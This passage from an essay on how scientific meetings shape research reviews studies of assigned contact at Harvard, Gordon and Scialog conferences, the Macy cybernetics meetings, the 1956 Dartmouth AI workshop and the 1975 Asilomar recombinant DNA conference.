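| Had not | about 1,050% | 9.4% |

In the first column, newcomers gained far more than people with earlier ties, while in the second they gained only half as much. Chai and Freeman attribute the drop to selection, since people who know nobody at a conference often go to find collaborators. Part of the gap also comes from how the gains are calculated. The first column shows the rise in the number of joint papers, while the second shows the rise in one plus that number, a common way to handle zeros. If newcomers went from 0.02 joint papers a year to 0.2, the rise would be 900% on the first scale and about 18% on the second. Newcomers therefore gained a lot relative to a starting point near zero, but people with earlier ties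 probably gained more papers.

Career stage and distance are doubtful instruments for attendance because they seem to be related to collaboration as well. Among attendees, Chai and Freeman found that junior researchers were 64% more likely than senior ones to form collaborations with others at the conference, and that people who lived nearby formed more than people who lived far away. Many of the conferences took place in New England, where biologists who lived close by also lived close to many other biologists.

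Attendance had no clear effect on how much people collaborated overall. As in New Orleans, the meeting seems to have affected whom they worked with more than how much. The study can't show what the off-the-record rule contributed, because all 15 conferences belonged to the same series.

### Scialog: a proposal within three days

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a non-profit funder in the United States, gives its organisers much more control. Its Scialog conferences last three days and follow a fixed sequence, which Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, describe:

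1. The organisers choose a topic, such as energy storage, and invite about 50 early-career scientists and about 10 senior ones to guide the discussions.
2. Before the meeting, participants fill in a survey on how well they know each other.
3. An algorithm assigns them to discussion groups of about ten people for 75 minutes and to small groups of three or four for half an hour. It aims to mix disciplines, methods and genders, to separate people with professional connections, and to avoid putting the same people together repeatedly.
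4. At the end, participants form their own teams of two to four and write 20 to 35 proposals between them. The organisers rule out some pairings of people who have already worked together.
5. The funder pays for five to eight of the proposals.

At the four Scialog conferences that Zajdela and colleagues analysed, between 3.5% and 6.3% of possible pairs joined the same team, compared with about 0.2% at Harvard. Most of the difference surely comes from the rules, since Scialog participants must find a partner at the meeting by the last day, while Harvard's applicants could bring one from anywhere.

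Pairs who formed a team had spent 63% more effective time together in the assigned groups than other pairs. Effective time is the length of a session divided by the number of people in the group, so 15 minutes in a group of four counts as much as 45 minutes in a group of twelve. But the algorithm did not assign people at random, and it might have grouped scientists who would have teamed up anyway.

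For one of the conferences, Zajdela and colleagues could test whether contact made a difference. The algorithm had produced many timetables nearly as good as the one the organisers used, and combining the best of them gave 2,500 alternatives. If contact made no difference, the eventual teammates should have spent about as much time together in a typical alternative as in the real timetable. In more than 99% of the alternatives they would have spent less, and the few exceptions all had the same small groups as the real timetable. Among pairs who had not known each other before, the odds of forming a team were 0.15 for those who shared a small group and 0.017 for those who could have shared one but did not. Zajdela and colleagues describe this as multiplying the chance of collaboration by 8.7.

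They also built a model of how a collaboration forms during a meeting. In its simplest version, a pair's probability of collaborating, *P*, changes according to

*rate of change of P = S × i × (1 − P) − W × (1 − i) × P*

where *i* is how intensely the two are interacting, from 0 to 1, *S* is the speed at which contact strengthens the prospect of working together, and *W* is the speed at which it fades without contact. For example, if *S* is 0.5, *W* is 1 and the two interact at half the maximum intensity, *P* settles at one third, where the two terms cancel out. When the session ends, *i* drops to 0 and *P* falls back towards zero, as though the two had forgotten each other.

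People who have had a good conversation usually remember it, so the full model gives *P* two resting points, one low and one high, with a barrier between them. A brief conversation leaves the pair on the low side. Above a critical intensity the barrier disappears, and if the contact lasts long enough, the pair stays near the higher point even after they stop talking. Zajdela and colleagues call this catalysis, by analogy with a substance that makes a chemical reaction easier to start. The model did better than seven rivals, and 84 of 85 data points fell within its 95% range. The team fitted it to each conference separately, so the match shows that it can describe these four meetings but not that it can predict the results of another.

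If the model is right, organisers should have each participant spend more time with fewer people, because the effects of several short encounters with different people may all fade. This conflicts somewhat with the Scialog algorithm, which is designed to introduce each participant to as many others as possible.

### Teams of three

Many Scialog teams have three members, and comparing pairs can't show whether it matters that all three met together. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, published in March 2026, examines this using data from the first meeting in each of four Scialog series. Of 113,908 possible trios, 52 formed a team. The following table shows how much ten minutes of effective time, or about half an hour in a group of three, multiplied the odds of forming a team. The middle two figures are calculated from the study's coefficients.

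| Contact among the three | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| All three in one group | 22 |
| All three pairs, but separately | about 13 |
| Two of the three pairs | about 7 |
| One pair only | 2.4 |

Meeting as a trio increased the odds of forming a team the most, but separate meetings were also associated with much higher odds. Three people with no assigned contact had only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of forming a team, and half an hour together raised it to about 1 in 900.

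The study presents these results as associations, not causal effects. They also rest on much less evidence than the number of trios suggests. The data cover 223 participants at four meetings, and at a meeting of 60 people each person belongs to 1,711 possible trios. One sociable participant who joins two teams can therefore affect the figures for thousands of trios. Because there were only 52 successes, a few such people could change the ranking in the middle of the table.

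### Meeting in person or online

Scialog moved some of its meetings online during the COVID-19 pandemic. An organiser can assign people to small groups online as easily as in person, so this format loses less than most by moving online. It still loses the meals and walks between sessions, and with them some of the unplanned discovery that matters at open conferences. *Higher-order interactions* mentions trade-offs for team formation, creativity, access and the environment, but its data come only from in-person meetings. Comparing Scialog's online meetings with its earlier ones would not isolate the effect of moving online, because it would also mean comparing a pandemic year with a normal one, and often a later meeting in a series with the first.

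Evidence on remote work in general is much broader but less direct. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.6 million preprints. The share of collaborations that crossed institutions fell between about 2015 and 2021 and then rose sharply. Meanwhile, preprints on subjects other than COVID-19 began to receive fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues infer that remote contact widened scientists' networks, but that the loss of chance meetings weakened the research.

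The inference goes well beyond the data, which do not record whether a team worked remotely or whether its members attended any meeting. The rise in collaboration between institutions also began around 2021, when people were starting to meet in person again. Fewer early citations could have many causes, including a change in how quickly people cite new work. An organiser cannot use this evidence to decide whether to hold a particular workshop online.

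### Can organisers engineer a field?

Zajdela and colleagues conclude that encounters at conferences help shape the future of science and that organisers can design them to produce more collaborations. The lottery at Harvard and the alternative timetables at Scialog are good evidence that assigned contact changes who works with whom, but much weaker evidence that it increases the total amount of collaboration.

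In both cases, a team formed in an assigned group may have replaced another team that would have done just as well. A faculty member at Harvard could lead only one application, and a Scialog participant has only three days to write proposals. If 100 scientists each need exactly one partner for a grant, they will form 50 pairs whether they choose freely or an organiser divides them between two rooms and everyone picks a partner from their own room. With the two rooms, though, a comparison of same-room pairs with different-room pairs would show an enormous effect of sharing a room.

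Researchers would have to compare whole meetings to find out whether a format creates more collaboration. They might ask the organisers of 40 workshops to assign discussion groups at 20 of them, chosen by lottery, and let people mix freely at the rest. None of these studies made such a comparison. The Harvard experiment used the same format in all twelve rooms, and the causal test at Scialog covers a single conference. With thousands of pairs, that test can measure the effect at that conference precisely, but it can't show whether the result depended on an unusually good facilitator, a topic that was ready for joint work or the money on offer.

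There is even less evidence that assigned contact improves research. Boudreau and colleagues say it was too early to judge whether the collaborations formed within rooms were better or worse than the others, and that such events take time away from other work. The six-year follow-up counted papers and citations between participants but did not assess the quality of the joint papers. At Scialog, neither the amount of contact between teammates nor their earlier acquaintance significantly affected whether a proposal won funding. The reviewers' choices are an imperfect measure of quality, but they are the only one that any of these studies applied to the new teams.

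The evidence for a change of agenda is a little stronger. Besides the borrowed keywords, Lane and colleagues report that pairs who had shared a room were more likely to publish in advanced imaging journals (21% against 6%). The first group published in 48 different journals and the second in 169, so each percentage may represent only about ten journals. When scientists whose fields differed or only partly overlapped cited each other, 43% of the cited papers had an imaging technology in the title if the two had shared a room, against 31% if they had not. Both comparisons leave out pairs who never published together or cited each other. The lottery made the rooms alike, but these smaller groups may not be, because sharing a room may have affected who ended up in them.

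Chai and Freeman also looked at topics, but only among people who attended, so their figures can't show that a Gordon conference changed anyone's direction. The best example of such a change comes from one of their interviews, in which a molecular biologist in Britain recalled that a Harvard visitor's talk about something completely different had made a few experiments seem worth doing.

In both of the meetings that assigned people to talk to one another, the funder had already made the largest decision about the agenda by choosing the topic. The topic of every Scialog conference is set before the participants are selected. At Harvard, the organisers turned away 36 statements of interest that fell outside the call for proposals. More than half of the people who came did not consider themselves imaging specialists, yet almost all of them had described a medical problem that imaging might solve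 before the meeting. The call and the $800,000 behind it had thus drawn hundreds of researchers towards one subject, at least while they were applying, while the room assignments led to about eight extra partnerships among them.

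## The Macy conferences and the Dartmouth workshop

The organisers at Harvard and Scialog chose topics that already had specialists. Soon after the Second World War, two American foundations funded invitation-only meetings on a subject that had hardly any specialists. Participants considered whether minds and machines work on common principles, so that one science could explain both. The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation funded ten conferences between 1946 and 1953 on what became known as cybernetics. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for a workshop in the summer of 1956 at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire, on what the organisers called "artificial intelligence".

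### A fixed group at the Macy conferences

Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the conferences for the Macy foundation, hoped that scientists from distant disciplines would develop a common language if they kept meeting. The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences* lists a core group of 21 at the first conference, in March 1946. The group included the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, several psychologists and psychiatrists, and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who chaired all ten meetings. Fremont-Smith planned to add no more than five guests each time, though nine came to the ninth conference. The group met roughly every six months until 1948 and then once a year, usually for two days in the same New York hotel.

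Nobody published proceedings of the first five conferences. At the sixth, the group invited a guest, Heinz von Foerster, to join and edit the transcripts, reportedly so that he could practise his English.

At the last conference, McCulloch summed up what he thought the members had agreed on. His *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* begins with *negative feedback*, in which the result of a system's last action corrects the next one. When a steam engine runs too fast, its governor reduces the steam. The members found the same pattern in the steering of ships, in reflexes and in the customs that keep small societies stable. They applied it so widely that at one point they grew tired of it and agreed to try to drop it for the rest of the conference.

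They also realized that feedback depends on information rather than energy. A thermostat can work with a very weak electrical signal, as long as the signal varies with the temperature. This led them to computers, codes, language and memory. They distinguished *analogue* devices, which represent a number by a continuous quantity such as voltage, from *digital* ones, which represent it by a pattern of separate states such as on and off. They never settled which kind the brain resembles.

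McCulloch admitted that "our consensus has never been unanimous". He thought the members' most notable agreement was that they had got to know one another better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves". As chairman, he deliberately called on people who disagreed, and he warned that the transcripts did not record those who agreed. The transcripts therefore probably exaggerate the quarrels, and McCulloch's summary relies on his own guess about what the silent members thought.

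The chairman, McCulloch, may have affected the topics too. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy later divided the discussions into about 54 units. Seventeen were about whether one logical model fits both brains and computers, which was McCulloch's research question. Eleven were about human and social communication, seven about neurosis and mental illness, and at most five about robots, which later became the popular image of cybernetics. But Dupuy chose the categories himself, and the foundation may have wanted McCulloch as chairman because his question was already central.

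Keeping the same members led to repetition and evidently made the group insular, even though it drew on many disciplines. At the first conference the physiologist Ralph Gerard argued that the brain is more analogue than digital, and he opened the seventh, four years later, with essentially the same argument. Newcomers found the group hard to join. Bateson wanted the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson as a permanent member, but others objected, and Erikson was uncomfortable with the group's interest in machines. The geneticist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had recommended, came once and later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme". Wiener and von Neumann told the first conference that their theories would be useful in economics and political science, but nobody representing either subject attended any of the ten conferences.

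At least one member changed his methods. When the psychologist Alex Bavelas joined at the fifth conference, he used the loosely defined concepts of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive whole patterns. By the eighth, he was reporting experiments on communication in small groups and using ideas closer to information theory. Repeated contact with engineers plausibly explains the change, though information theory was spreading widely in those years and he might have encountered it anyway.

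### What became of cybernetics

The group was slow to name its subject, using three different titles for its first four conferences, including "Teleological Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems". Wiener published his book *Cybernetics* in 1948, and the following year von Foerster, daunted by the current title, suggested using Wiener's word instead. The others agreed so warmly that Wiener left the room to hide his tears. By 1951 both Wiener and von Neumann had dropped out.

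In 1952 McCulloch complained that members had conflicting schedules and that secrecy kept some from discussing their work. After the final conference, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber, an assistant editor, thought the discussion so empty that he threatened to resign if anyone published it. The editors printed only the papers.

Cybernetics did better as a set of ideas than as a discipline. Feedback and information became ordinary concepts in engineering and biology, but the people who kept the name split between systems engineering, the study of the brain, and social sciences such as family therapy. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, notes that historians usually blame outside causes such as a lack of funding, and looks instead for a philosophical weakness in the movement's idea of a machine. The format of the conferences may be a simpler explanation. Fremont-Smith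 wanted communication between the sciences, and in meetings designed for that purpose nobody had the job of training students or listing open problems. The American Society for Cybernetics finds little evidence that even the core members were consciously trying to define a new field. The format still has admirers, and *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) describes #NewMacy, an initiative named after the original meetings.

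### The Dartmouth proposal

John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth, had a different format in mind. He had heard of a successful RAND Corporation summer study on a defence topic, and he thought that several people working full time on intelligent machines might make similar progress. He wrote the proposal in August 1955 with Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories.

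McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for a "2 month, 10 man study". They based it on a conjecture: in principle, people could describe learning and all the other parts of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate them. If a carefully selected group worked on it together for a summer, they expected a significant advance on at least one of the main problems. They listed seven topics:

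- programming computers, where they saw the shortage of good programs as a bigger obstacle than the limits of the machines;
- getting a computer to use language;
- "neuron nets", or how to arrange simulated neurons so that they form concepts;
- measuring how much work a calculation needs;
- machines that improve themselves;
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data;
- the part that randomness plays in creative thinking.

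In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), written from memory, McCarthy says he asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000 and received $7,500. Robert Morison, who handled the request for the foundation, called the grant a "modest gamble" on a field his colleagues found hard to grasp.

### Who came, and for how long

The best records of the summer are the notes of two participants, Trenchard More and Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff worked for a research company in New York and wanted machines to learn by predicting. His widow, Grace Solomonoff, uses both sets of notes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, which openly takes his point of view.

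In May 1956 McCarthy expected 11 people: six for the whole period, three for four weeks and two for two weeks. But two of the six full-time participants never came, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed for the full eight weeks or so. Rochester was busy with a new IBM computer and sent More in his place for three weeks. More took attendance for two of those weeks and recorded three to seven people a day, an average of 4.4. Even Minsky is missing from his records for the first of the two weeks.

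Lists of the Dartmouth participants differ. Ray Solomonoff listed 20 people who came, one of them unnamed, and many visitors stayed for a day or less. McCarthy lost his own record, and the list of 47 names he sent round afterwards includes people who were only interested in the subject.

McCarthy's explanations for the poor attendance differ. In an interview many years later, he blamed other commitments and a grant that was too small. In 1987 he doubted that the group had spent all of its $7,500 grant, and said that the money had arrived in December, when most people already had plans for the summer. Even so, a larger grant might have persuaded some of them to change those plans.

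The people who did come never agreed on a joint project. On 7 August, with less than two weeks left, McCarthy asked them about working on chess. According to Ray Solomonoff's notes, Rochester and the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge were willing, Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with the problem, and Minsky was firmly against it and wanted to work on geometry. Minsky had bet before the workshop that the participants would reach "unprecedented agreement on philosophical and language matters", but one afternoon some of them had to look up "heuristic" in a dictionary.

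The workshop produced no final report. McCarthy planned to present several papers from the summer at a symposium that September, but he missed a deadline and the proceedings included only two. Ray Solomonoff wrote that the project "wasn't very suggestive". He valued it mainly because he had written a paper there, met interesting people, and seen "how poor most thought in this field is". Trenchard More viewed the project much more favorably and named many people who had influenced him.

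Some conversations did influence later work. Ray Solomonoff asked McCarthy how to predict the next symbol in a long sequence that describes events in the world. The next day McCarthy asked him to imagine finding a computer in an old house that had just printed that sequence, and suggested that he would bet on whatever it printed next. The remark helped lead Solomonoff to *algorithmic probability*, which predicts by considering the programs that could have produced the data so far and giving the shortest ones the most weight. McCarthy developed an idea for handling lists of symbols, which came from two other participants, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, into the programming language Lisp. Minsky's proposal for geometry led a physicist at IBM, who had not attended, to write a program that was proving theorems by 1959.

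### Why "artificial intelligence"

McCarthy and Shannon had already given a modest title, *Automata Studies*, to a book of papers they were editing on related subjects. Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and had ruled out any title that suggested machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so he wanted a name for the summer project that stated its goal openly.

McCarthy also wanted to avoid cybernetics. In his review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that cybernetics' concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him, and that he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him.

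The name distanced the project from Wiener and his programme, but much less from the other cyberneticians. At least four of the 20 people on Ray Solomonoff's list had attended Macy conferences: Shannon, McCulloch, the engineer Julian Bigelow and the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby. The organisers had also invited Donald MacKay, another Macy guest, for the whole summer.

A field's name can influence its agenda because it implies what counts as a good result. A good result in cybernetics would be a principle that holds for both animals and machines, while in automata studies it might be a theorem about abstract machines. McCarthy and colleagues defined the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By that standard, a program that proves theorems in logic is a success even if it reveals nothing about the brain.

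The definition also excluded some kinds of computing. Haigh, the historian who disputes the standard story of Garmisch, points out in *Conjoined Twins* (Communications of the ACM) that an earlier popular writer had regarded every digital computer as a thinking machine. The pioneers of AI reserved the word "thinking" for activities that were hard to program. Proving a theorem counted, but running a payroll or solving an equation numerically did not. As a result, activities stopped counting as AI once ordinary programming could handle them.

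Not everyone adopted the name "artificial intelligence" at once. Newell and Simon, whose work best fitted the definition, called their subject "complex information processing" for some years.

### Did Dartmouth found the field?

Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls the workshop the birth of the field. An article from the University of Sydney (2024) goes further, tracing everything known about machine learning and neural networks back to that summer. Historians are more sceptical. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to study how closely the three subjects were connected in the 1950s. Grace Solomonoff quotes the phrase "a piece of AI mythology" from his article.

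AI research began before the Dartmouth workshop, and Cordeschi (2007) describes the earlier programs and debates in *AI Turns Fifty*. In 1952 Anthony Oettinger published a program, written at Cambridge in England, that simulated a child sent shopping. It searched the shops at random, stored where it had found each article and went straight to the right shop the next time. Arthur Samuel of IBM had a program that played checkers in 1952 and one that learned to play better in 1954. In December 1955 Newell and Simon worked by hand through the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems in logic. A symposium in March 1955 covered analogue and digital computing, creativity, pattern recognition and how to give computers common sense.

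The workshop does not seem to have changed many people's direction either. McCarthy recalled that those already working on AI mostly kept to their earlier approaches, and that those who worked mainly on other problems did not take up AI.

The strongest evidence for the claim is the participants' later careers. McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading American centres for AI research, at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon. According to Haigh, all four were among the first 11 people to win the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science. But much of this is a selection effect. Newell and Simon had started their work about two years before the workshop and were invited because of it, and McCarthy and Minsky had known each other since at least 1952. McCarthy thought it hard to see how the pioneers could have failed to meet early.

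The name "artificial intelligence" probably helped the field raise money. In 1958 McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, and he responded with enthusiasm rather than "a blank stare". McCarthy credited the Dartmouth project for this, though he had an obvious interest in the success of a name he had chosen. He attributed the field's later growth in America largely to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a new defence funder with new money, and to the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who agreed to run its computing research office. Both Wiesner and Licklider had been guests at Macy conferences, and neither appears on Ray Solomonoff's list for Dartmouth. The Macy network may therefore also have helped AI by making influential people familiar with the idea of thinking machines.

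The name "artificial intelligence" did not depend on the workshop. It was in the proposal of August 1955, and Cordeschi found that John Mauchly, one of the builders of the ENIAC computer, used it publicly at a symposium in March 1956, three months before the workshop began. To apply for funding, four people had to define a subject in a few pages, and this probably did more for the field than the workshop itself. In Lampel and Meyer's terms, Dartmouth was at most a field-configuring event with a weak mandate. It recorded research already under way and may have sped up the field's growth by giving it a name that funders remembered.

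### Did the workshop narrow the agenda?

After 1956 most AI researchers turned to *symbolic* methods, in which a program manipulates symbols according to explicit rules. Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between simulated neurons, later fell out of favour for decades. The Dartmouth workshop is an obvious possible cause, because Newell and Simon presented the leading symbolic program there.

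Neither the proposal nor the guest list supports this explanation. In the proposal, McCarthy and colleagues listed neural networks as a separate topic and named nine people who had worked on them. McCulloch, who had helped invent the mathematical model of a neuron, attended the workshop, as did Rochester, who was simulating networks at IBM. One of the two papers that reached the September proceedings, which Rochester co-wrote, was about groups of simulated neurons. Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* finds early forms of both statistical and neural approaches in the proposal and concludes that all these ideas were being considered from the start.

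The clearest case of narrowing is Minsky, who had written his doctoral thesis on neural networks. He later said that Ray Solomonoff's early ideas about predicting with symbols had "completely replaced" his older approach, and Grace Solomonoff dates the change to the summer at Dartmouth. If the workshop caused the change, that was an important effect, given how influential Minsky became. But he wrote this more than 50 years later, in a tribute to Solomonoff after his death. The two men were also friends before the workshop, and Minsky had recommended Solomonoff for it, so they would probably have discussed these ideas anyway.

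Participants discussed Solomonoff's probabilistic approach at the workshop, but it had little effect on their work. He was the only participant who concentrated entirely on probability. He gave two talks and circulated a paper, and Minsky, McCarthy and Shannon all commented on his ideas. McCarthy still thought that probabilistic methods would require too much searching, and most of the others continued to work on logic or on single problems such as checkers. In *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), Grace Solomonoff describes how he championed probability in AI through the decades when it was unpopular.

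Haigh also cites an analysis of citations in which work on neural networks was more prominent than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell far behind it only in the 1970s and 1980s. If the workshop had turned the field against neural networks, the decline should have appeared much sooner.

Several later causes fit the dates better. In the 1960s the leaders of the new laboratories drew firmer boundaries around AI, excluding some topics it had inherited from cybernetics. *Computers and Thought* (1963), an influential collection of papers, gave teachers a syllabus before there were textbooks. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of a simple type of neural network that had been popular with early researchers. Newell recalled that people who worked on such systems ended up in electrical engineering departments, while AI researchers went into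 computer science.

Early results may also have mattered. In Rochester's first simulation, the neurons failed to organise themselves as the theory predicted, and he had to revise the theory and try again with a network of 63 neurons. By August 1956 a computer had printed the Logic Theorist's first proof. A young researcher choosing between the two approaches could see which one was producing results, even without having been to Dartmouth.

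## The Asilomar meetings on biotechnology, 1975 and 2025

The molecular biologists who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 had to decide whether to restart experiments that their field had paused the year before, and the organisers wanted a consensus statement by noon on the last day. Participants at the Macy conferences and at Dartmouth had been free to disagree without reaching a decision. In February 2025 another group met at Asilomar, which had also hosted a meeting on AI in 2017, and later published 27 separate texts. The 2025 organisers knew the criticisms of the 1975 format and changed most of it.

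### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. To make it, they cut DNA with *restriction enzymes*, which sever it at particular sequences. One of these enzymes, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces it has cut from any two organisms can join. Scientists can then attach a gene to a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA found in bacteria, and put it into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacteria copy the gene as they multiply and may also make the protein it encodes. Drug companies now produce insulin with engineered microbes.

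In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria could grow in people's intestines. Berg postponed the experiment and asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on tumour viruses. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reconstructs what followed from tapes, archives and interviews. He was an interested party, because in July 1975 he became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funded much of this research and later issued the rules for it.

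The first Asilomar meeting, in January 1973, barely discussed recombinant DNA. About 100 scientists, nearly all of them American, reviewed the dangers of working with viruses and found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH who had been reluctant to share his hybrid viruses, recalled that participants left less worried about laboratory viruses.

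The alarm about recombinant DNA came from a meeting on another subject. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at a Gordon conference, one of the off-the-record series that Chai and Freeman studied. He mentioned unpublished work in which he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and put them into *E. coli*. By one account, Cohen had made him promise not to mention it. Someone called out that researchers could now combine any DNA, and two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. The chairs scheduled half an hour for it on the last morning, when many people had already left. Those who remained voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), only a slim majority wanted to publish the request.

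The Academy turned to Berg, who chose six colleagues and met them for one day in April 1974. That July, the seven and four others published a letter, signed by all eleven, asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. Scientists seem to have deferred the experiments as asked.

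### Four days in February 1975

Berg chaired the organising committee for the new meeting, which also included David Baltimore, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer from the United States and Sydney Brenner from Britain. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* explains that the committee limited attendance to encourage a frank discussion. It invited people chosen by the session chairs, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. Berg settled the final list. The committee counted 155 participants: 83 from the United States, 51 from other countries and 21 from the news media. Other accounts give totals as low as 140, and Fredrickson lists only 16 journalists. The journalists had to promise not to file stories until the meeting ended.

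Three working groups prepared draft recommendations. Richard Novick led the group on plasmids and recruited its members from a task force on naming plasmids. Donald Brown led the group on DNA from *eukaryotes*, organisms such as animals and plants whose cells have a nucleus. The organisers chose Aaron Shatkin to lead the group on animal viruses, partly because he understood tumour viruses but was not working on them at the time. His group misunderstood the schedule and had to write its two-page report the night before the meeting opened.

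The groups disagreed about how strict to be. Novick's group sorted experiments into six classes and wanted to ban the most dangerous. Brown's group put every "shotgun" experiment, which inserts random fragments of an organism's DNA, in its highest hazard class. Shatkin's group thought the existing rules for tumour viruses would be enough for most work. Lewis, a member of Shatkin's group, wrote his own minority report asking scientists to wait for safer carriers of DNA.

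On the second day, Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked Novick's group how many of them had handled organisms that can cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had helped launch the pause, now wanted to end it without the restrictions the group proposed.

Two ideas made agreement easier. The first was to grade experiments by risk and match the precautions to the grade, which Berg later said had "turned the debate around". Grading gave people who disagreed about the whole field a narrower question to negotiate. Brenner promoted the second idea, *biological containment*, which meant using bacteria, plasmids and viruses that could not survive outside the laboratory. Several participants spent their free time designing them in unscheduled workshops, and one group had a safer virus on paper by the next morning. Berg and the other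 organisers later credited these workshops with helping to produce the near-unanimous result.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described what might happen if the scientists failed to act. One of them, Roger Dworkin, explained how the courts could hold scientists liable for injuries and suggested that the Department of Labor might regulate their laboratories. Another, Alexander Capron, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned that less well-informed outsiders might step in. Fredrickson believes the session made the scientists more determined to show they could finish what they had started.

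The organising committee spent that night writing a provisional statement and handed out copies in the morning. Berg hoped to reach consensus informally, but Brenner forced a vote on one sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands in favour. The participants then argued over details and voted on some amendments. When the lunch bell rang, Berg asked who supported the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not vote for wording he had not seen. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

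The organisers had not set a threshold for endorsement. According to Peterson, they were wary of committing to a vote without knowing how it would go. The lack of a threshold made no difference because so few people were opposed, but if 50 had raised their hands, nobody could have said whether the statement had passed.

Cohen's objection was reasonable, because the published text differed from the one the participants voted on. The organising committee redrafted it afterwards to reflect the votes and the written comments sent in later. The committee also left out one section that the participants had never discussed. The Academy's reviewers approved the new version in May.

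### What they agreed

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
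| Moderate | Putting random fragments of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Making a virulent human germ resistant to a useful antibiotic | Air locks, showers, treatment of exhaust air, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists were to defer a few experiments altogether, including copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of a culture that could make something harmful.

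The published statement gives little idea of the dissent. Berg and colleagues wrote that "few, if any" believed the methods to be free of risk. They did not mention that Watson had thought there was no danger, or that Lewis had wanted stricter conditions than the rest of his group.

Berg and colleagues called their 1975 classification of experiments provisional, expected later evidence to move experiments up or down it, and asked for annual meetings to reassess the risks. These measures gave some protection against settling on an answer too early. They also conceded that little was known about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory, and that molecular biologists did not usually study this. The guest list had contributed to this gap. Philippe Kourilsky, one of the French participants, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

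### From the statement to the 1976 guidelines

The organisers' 1974 letter had asked NIH to create a committee, which first met the day after the conference ended. It immediately adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Few funders act on a meeting's conclusions within a day, and NIH could do so only because the organisers had requested the committee in advance.

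Turning the statement into permanent guidelines took another 16 months. In the summer of 1975 the NIH committee adopted a draft at a meeting that some of its more cautious members missed. Many scientists thought the draft weakened what they had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a letter of protest, and NIH appointed a more cautious subcommittee to write another draft. The full committee tightened the rules in December. A few members' absence from one meeting had changed the draft, but this time others could read it and object before it took effect.

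Fredrickson then decided the public had to have a say. He put the guidelines before a second committee of 20 people, only four of whom were scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included two students, two ethicists and a judge. He also invited comments from groups such as the Sierra Club and the League of Women Voters. NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. It had no regulatory power, so the guidelines bound only its own laboratories and the researchers it funded.

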